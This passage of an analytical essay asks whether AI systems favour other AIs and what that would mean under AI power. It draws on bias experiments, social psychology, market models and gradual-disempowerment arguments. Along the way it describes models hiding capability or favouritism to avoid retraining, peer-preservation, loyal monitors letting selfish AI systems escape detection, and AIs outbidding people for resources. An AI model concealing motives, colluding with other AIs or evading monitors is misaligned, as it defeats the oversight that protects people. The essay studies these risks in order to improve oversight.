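A defender could reply that a model may show less bias when authors are openly labelled, just as employers rarely admit to prejudice. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. In the experiments without labels, the AI author always wrote in an AI style, so a preference for AI authors can't be separated from a preference for that style. A better test would use two suppliers with similar prose and let an agent discover for itself, for example from account records, that one of them is an AI.

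### Is it a motive or a habit?

Suppose an AI purchasing agent usually picks suppliers with AI-written offers, and the company then replaces the offers with a table of prices and delivery dates. If the agent only preferred AI prose, it would stop favouring those suppliers. If it wanted AI suppliers to do well, it would look for other ways to identify them, or find reasons to distrust the table.

The peer-preservation experiments come closest to showing such a motive, because the models used different methods to reach the same outcome. But the models were about as lenient towards human employees as towards other AIs, so they may have been trying to spare any colleague.

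Predicting whether AI systems would favour AI if they held power requires knowing what their current behaviour depends on, because no system has yet been in that situation. If the behaviour comes from a taste for AI prose, for example, it gives no reason to expect that an AI would divide hospital beds or electricity unfairly. The cause may not matter when the behaviour has already been observed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats whatever AI systems reliably do as their preferences and makes no claim about their inner states. By that standard, a dependable habit counts as much as a motive, and a seller whose offers an agent always rejects loses the sale in either case.

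### Would it survive training and greater ability?

Developers have good reason to remove any motive to favour AI, since no customer wants a purchasing agent that pays AI suppliers extra. Models trained on human preferences showed less bias towards "us" than base models did. In Chen's sharing games, a group label alone produced almost no bias in the newest models.

Developers' public statements differ on how models should treat other AI systems. Anthropic's promise to try to preserve retired models' weights could encourage concern for other AI systems, while OpenAI's plan to make its models distrust unapproved messages from other agents could weaken it. Neither policy includes an instruction for models to put AI systems ahead of people.

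Later experience could still bring the bias back. Training on partisan tweets greatly increased it in older models, and GPT-6 Astra, which was fair by default, copied favouritism from an invented history. A capable model might also learn to hide the motive. Mohseni models a situation in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and shows that if the drawbacks of hiding are small enough, all highly capable systems hide their ability, whether or not they share people's goals. If developers retrained every model that showed favouritism, a model that wanted to keep its favouritism would have a similar incentive to hide it. As models improved, a test that found no favouritism would then be weaker evidence that the motive was absent, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the motive was present.

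Selection could matter more than training once AI systems spread according to how well they do. Mohseni considers variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Generous systems leave people a share *x* of their resources, and selfish ones leave them nothing. Monitors catch a selfish system with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of what it has. Selfish systems spread when

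*σq* < *x*.

Suppose generous systems leave people 20%. If monitors catch 80% of selfish systems and take half of what those systems have, the expected loss is 40% and selfish systems cannot spread. If monitors catch only 30%, the expected loss falls to 15% and selfish systems spread.

This is a reason to expect AI systems to remain indifferent to people, but not to expect them to stay loyal to other AI systems. A system that gives resources to other AI systems also keeps less for itself, so the same selection would work against it unless the others gave resources in return.

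### Would a system in control act on it?

Social psychologists have tested how power affects favouritism in people. Sachdev and Bourhis (1985), in *Social categorization and power differentials in group relations*, repeated Tajfel's experiment with arbitrary groups, but gave the groups anything from none of the power to all of it. According to Bourhis and Gagnon in the *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology*, groups with 100%, 70%, 50% and even 30% of the power favoured their own members, though they also gave weight to equal shares. Groups with no power did not discriminate. They chose equal shares and a high total for both sides, which was their best chance of getting anything.

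The result at 30% is less certain than the one at zero, because Sachdev (1985), in *Power and Status in Majority - Minority Relations*, reports that discrimination vanished in groups with "little or no power". Sachdev also found that sorting people into groups was enough to make them prejudiced, even when they could not act on it, so taking away power stopped the discrimination but not the prejudice.

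In a later experiment, *Power and status differentials in minority and majority group relations*, Sachdev and Bourhis (1991) varied power, status and group size together. The 160 subjects, students in Ontario, gave out points for other people's creative work. Members of dominant groups discriminated much more than members of subordinate ones, and power predicted behaviour better than status or group size. Minorities with both power and high status discriminated most, and only they gave no weight to equal shares. Bourhis and Gagnon suggest that these minorities felt unable to risk being generous to a majority that might threaten them. Minorities with neither power nor high status favoured the other group over their own.

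#### From students to machines

The finding about powerless groups applies most easily to AI, because it depends on incentives more than on feelings. An AI under close human supervision may treat people fairly because that is its best strategy, so its fairness is weak evidence of what it would do without supervision. The agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had full control over the points and still gave recipients described as human about an even split. But these were points in a game, and the model's developer could still retrain it.

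It is much less clear whether power would make an AI more biased. *Social power* (Brauer and Bourhis, 2006) reviews an experiment in which people randomly given power became more accepting of group hierarchy and, as a result, more prejudiced. A machine may have nothing like the pride or comfort that could cause this. Bourhis and Gagnon report that only subjects who identified strongly with their group discriminated, and no experiment has shown that models identify with AI in this way.

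*The Effect of Conflict and Power Differentials on Social Identity* reports that differences in power affected discrimination directly, not by strengthening people's identification with their group. If so, power might change an AI's behaviour even without a strong group identity. An AI could also imitate what it has read about how rulers treat their subjects. Researchers could test whether power itself corrupts models by giving agents 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% control over how to divide points between people and AI systems. If it does, the agents should treat people worse as their control increases.

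Power doesn't always make people harsher. Brauer and Bourhis cite research in which powerful people who were responsible for others' welfare paid more attention to them as individuals, and in which power reduced racism among people who cared about others' needs. Developers try to give models a similar sense of responsibility. If the training works, power might make an AI more helpful by giving it more means to help.

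Power is more worrying when its holder is insecure. In another experiment in the same review, bosses whose position was under threat gave the smallest rewards to subordinates they expected to be incompetent. *New majorities' abuse of power* (Prislin et al., 2011) found that groups that had just become the majority were most hostile to outsiders when they felt little control and others approved of the hostility. An AI that had recently gained power and suspected that people might still switch it off would be in a comparable position. If the comparison holds, people would be in more danger during a transfer of power than long after it.

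Even so, these experiments suggest that people would get a smaller share, not that they would be subjugated. Most of the powerful groups still gave weight to equal shares. Bourhis and Gagnon note that the most hostile strategy, giving outsiders as little as possible whatever one's own group receives, has not appeared in minimal-group experiments, though researchers had not looked for it. Favouritism therefore needs something besides power, such as a threat or a long conflict, to become oppression.

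### What each kind of favouritism would do to people

The word "bias" covers several possible preferences, which would lead to very different lives for people under AI control.

| What AI systems favour | Likely result for people | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an AI style | Lost sales and jobs, without hostility | Having an AI rewrite the text, or judges that ignore style |
| Their own model line | Rival AI factions, with people caught between them | Factions that need human support |
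| All AI systems, without hostility to people | Neglect and a smaller share | A guaranteed minimum for people |
| All AI systems, with hostility to people | Subjugation | Keeping such systems out of power |
| Humans | Protection for those the system recognises as human | A reliable way to prove that one is human |

Rival factions might show less in-group bias when there are more than two of them. *The minimal group paradigm* describes an experiment with three arbitrary groups in which subjects showed no significant in-group bias. The suggested explanation is that two groups invite people to think in terms of "us" and "them", and a third makes this less natural. A world with several AI developers and many human institutions has more than two sides. However, this result may hold only for artificial groups, and real factions often form alliances until only two camps remain.

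The difference between favouritism and hostility would show when there was enough for everyone. Suppose an AI manages a region's electricity. During a shortage, a system that favoured AI and a system that was hostile to people would both cut off a town before a data centre. Once the shortage ended, the system that favoured AI would restore the town's supply, since the data centre would still have enough power, but the hostile one might not.

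A norm of favouring humans would be the best of these outcomes, but it could conflict with the remedy for style bias. Someone who has an AI write all her messages may avoid being marked down by a judge that favours AI prose, but an agent may then mistake her for software and withhold the treatment it reserves for people. Wang and colleagues found this weakness in their agents.

People could also be well treated and still have no say. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's distinction between three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Hostile systems would probably dominate people, while systems that prefer AI prose could incapacitate those who don't write that way. Even an AI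 that put people first could disenfranchise them by deciding on its own what was good for them.

### Markets that prefer AI

Most of the losses in the table could happen even if AI systems don't see themselves as a group. *AI-AI Bias* describes two ways a preference for AI-written text could harm people through ordinary trade.

In the more conservative scenario, AI systems remain assistants. Companies use them to sort through job applications, offers and proposals, and the assistants favour those that another AI helped to write. People then have to pay for a good writing model to offset this bias, a cost that *AI-AI Bias* calls a "gate tax", and those who can't pay lose opportunities. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.

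The tax might cost people little money, since the judges that Fang and colleagues tested often preferred even a very small model's writing to a person's. But access to AI also depends on education and contacts. If part of the bias is prejudice about class or nationality, the tax could fall hardest on the people least able to avoid it.

In the more speculative scenario, AI agents trade as independent businesses, and their owners keep the best writing models to themselves. Agents that prefer each other's offers gradually deal mainly with each other, even if none of them intends this. People could no longer escape the bias by buying access to those models.

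Competition may not eliminate bias against humans. In a perfectly competitive market, a buyer who turns down a better human offer pays more than a competitor who accepts it, and eventually loses out. *AI-AI Bias* argues that bias can persist in more realistic models, in which finding a partner takes time and people reason imperfectly. If nearly all buyers use AI models with the same bias, there are also few unbiased competitors left to profit from the offers that the others reject.

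#### Five choices in a row

A small preference can have a large effect when it applies repeatedly. Before a freelancer gets a contract, her proposal may have to pass a search ranking, a first screening, a shortlist, a comparison of finalists and a budget check. Suppose a model makes all five choices, and at each stage human work gets through 40% of the time and AI work 60%. Starting with 10,000 proposals of each kind, the number that pass every stage is

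10,000 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 102 by humans, and 10,000 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 778 by AI.

Human work gets through about 13% as often as AI work, even though it did two thirds as well at each stage.

The calculation assumes that the choice at each stage is independent. If the same model judged all five stages, a proposal that passed the first because of its style would probably pass the others too. In the extreme case, the first stage would decide everything, and human work would get through 67% as often as AI work. If the choices were independent but people with no preference made two of the five, the figure would rise from 13% to 30%.

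The losses can also build up over time. *AI-AI Bias* points out that people who lose a contract have less capital to compete for the next one, and that AI agents dealing mostly with each other form networks that leave people out. Human businesses may eventually become worse for lack of money and experience, which would give even an unbiased buyer a sound reason to avoid them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

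Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI sought power or wished them harm.

In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without them. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and she can pay for it because she works too. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate people and listen to them. Cultures also depend on people, because an ideology that destroys its believers usually disappears with them.

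These reasons would weaken if AI did the work. Firms that kept people in charge would lose to faster ones that didn't, and most income would no longer go to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less. Companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion to favour more automation, so losing control in one area would make it harder to keep control in the others. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement.

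Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A preference for AI suppliers would bring both outcomes closer by displacing people whose work was still good enough, though either could happen without favouritism.

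#### What the critics answer

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that losing wages would not make humanity as a whole poor. People own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. Governments could also heavily tax any wages AI systems earned and give the money to people. On this view, the danger is that a few people own most of the capital. The convincing versions of the argument therefore end with a small human elite in power, or depend on AI systems that do not do what people want. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI.

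This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is less reassuring for most people. One of Mohseni's results supports the worry about an elite. People can bargain with an AI only if they control something it cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. If several groups sell the same thing, they undercut one another until none of them gains. A small group that controlled the supply could do well for a long time, while everyone else depended on its goodwill or the AI's.

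Ownership and voting rights also need someone to enforce them. A pensioner's shares are worth something because courts and police protect her claim to them. If AI systems did that work, her income would depend on whether they kept respecting her claim, and she would have no wages to fall back on.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of control leads to another, but hardly any ways people notice and push back. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it does. A panic can ruin a sound bank, and fear of AI could likewise cause a major conflict before AI systems had much power.

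Large social changes have rarely happened without opposition, which supports Jedlička's view. But opposition would not necessarily make people safer. A struggle between humans and AI would involve a perceived threat and split society into two camps, and in Brewer's account both help turn favouritism into hostility. AI systems trained on text about such a struggle might develop a hostility to people that experiments have not found so far.

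### An AI that needs nothing from people

A more hopeful view is that AI systems would need people and so treat them well, or at worst leave them alone. Mohseni tests this with a model in which people and an AI that is indifferent to them divide one unit of resources.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. People then need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce with all the resources but no human help. By giving people a share *x*, it gets their help but keeps only 1 − *x* of the resources. It gains from the deal only if

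1 − *x* > *θ*.

If *θ* is 0.7, the AI could give people up to 30%, which is more than the 20% they need. If *θ* is 0.9, it would give them less than 10%, and every deal it would accept leaves them worse off than before AI. These figures assume that people cannot harm the AI if talks fail, and that a 20% share is enough to keep them working. Even when a good deal is possible, an AI with much stronger bargaining power can push people down towards what they would have if talks failed.

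Mohseni accepts that an AI with no use for people's resources could leave people alone. But an AI with open-ended goals would have a use for land, energy and materials, and it could take these from people simply by outbidding them. The model depends on AI needing people less as it becomes more capable. The model is also less worrying if an AI's goals can be satisfied, since the AI might then easily spare people a small share of a much larger economy.

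In this model, people could be equally badly off under an AI that is loyal to other AI systems and one that is indifferent to people. Loyalty would matter more in AI systems that monitor other AI systems. In the earlier example, selfish systems would take over if loyal monitors let most of them go, cutting the share caught from 80% to 30%.

Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the group of AI systems they watch. A monitor from another developer could be enough if models favour only their own model family, but people would have to do more of the checking themselves if models favour AI in general.
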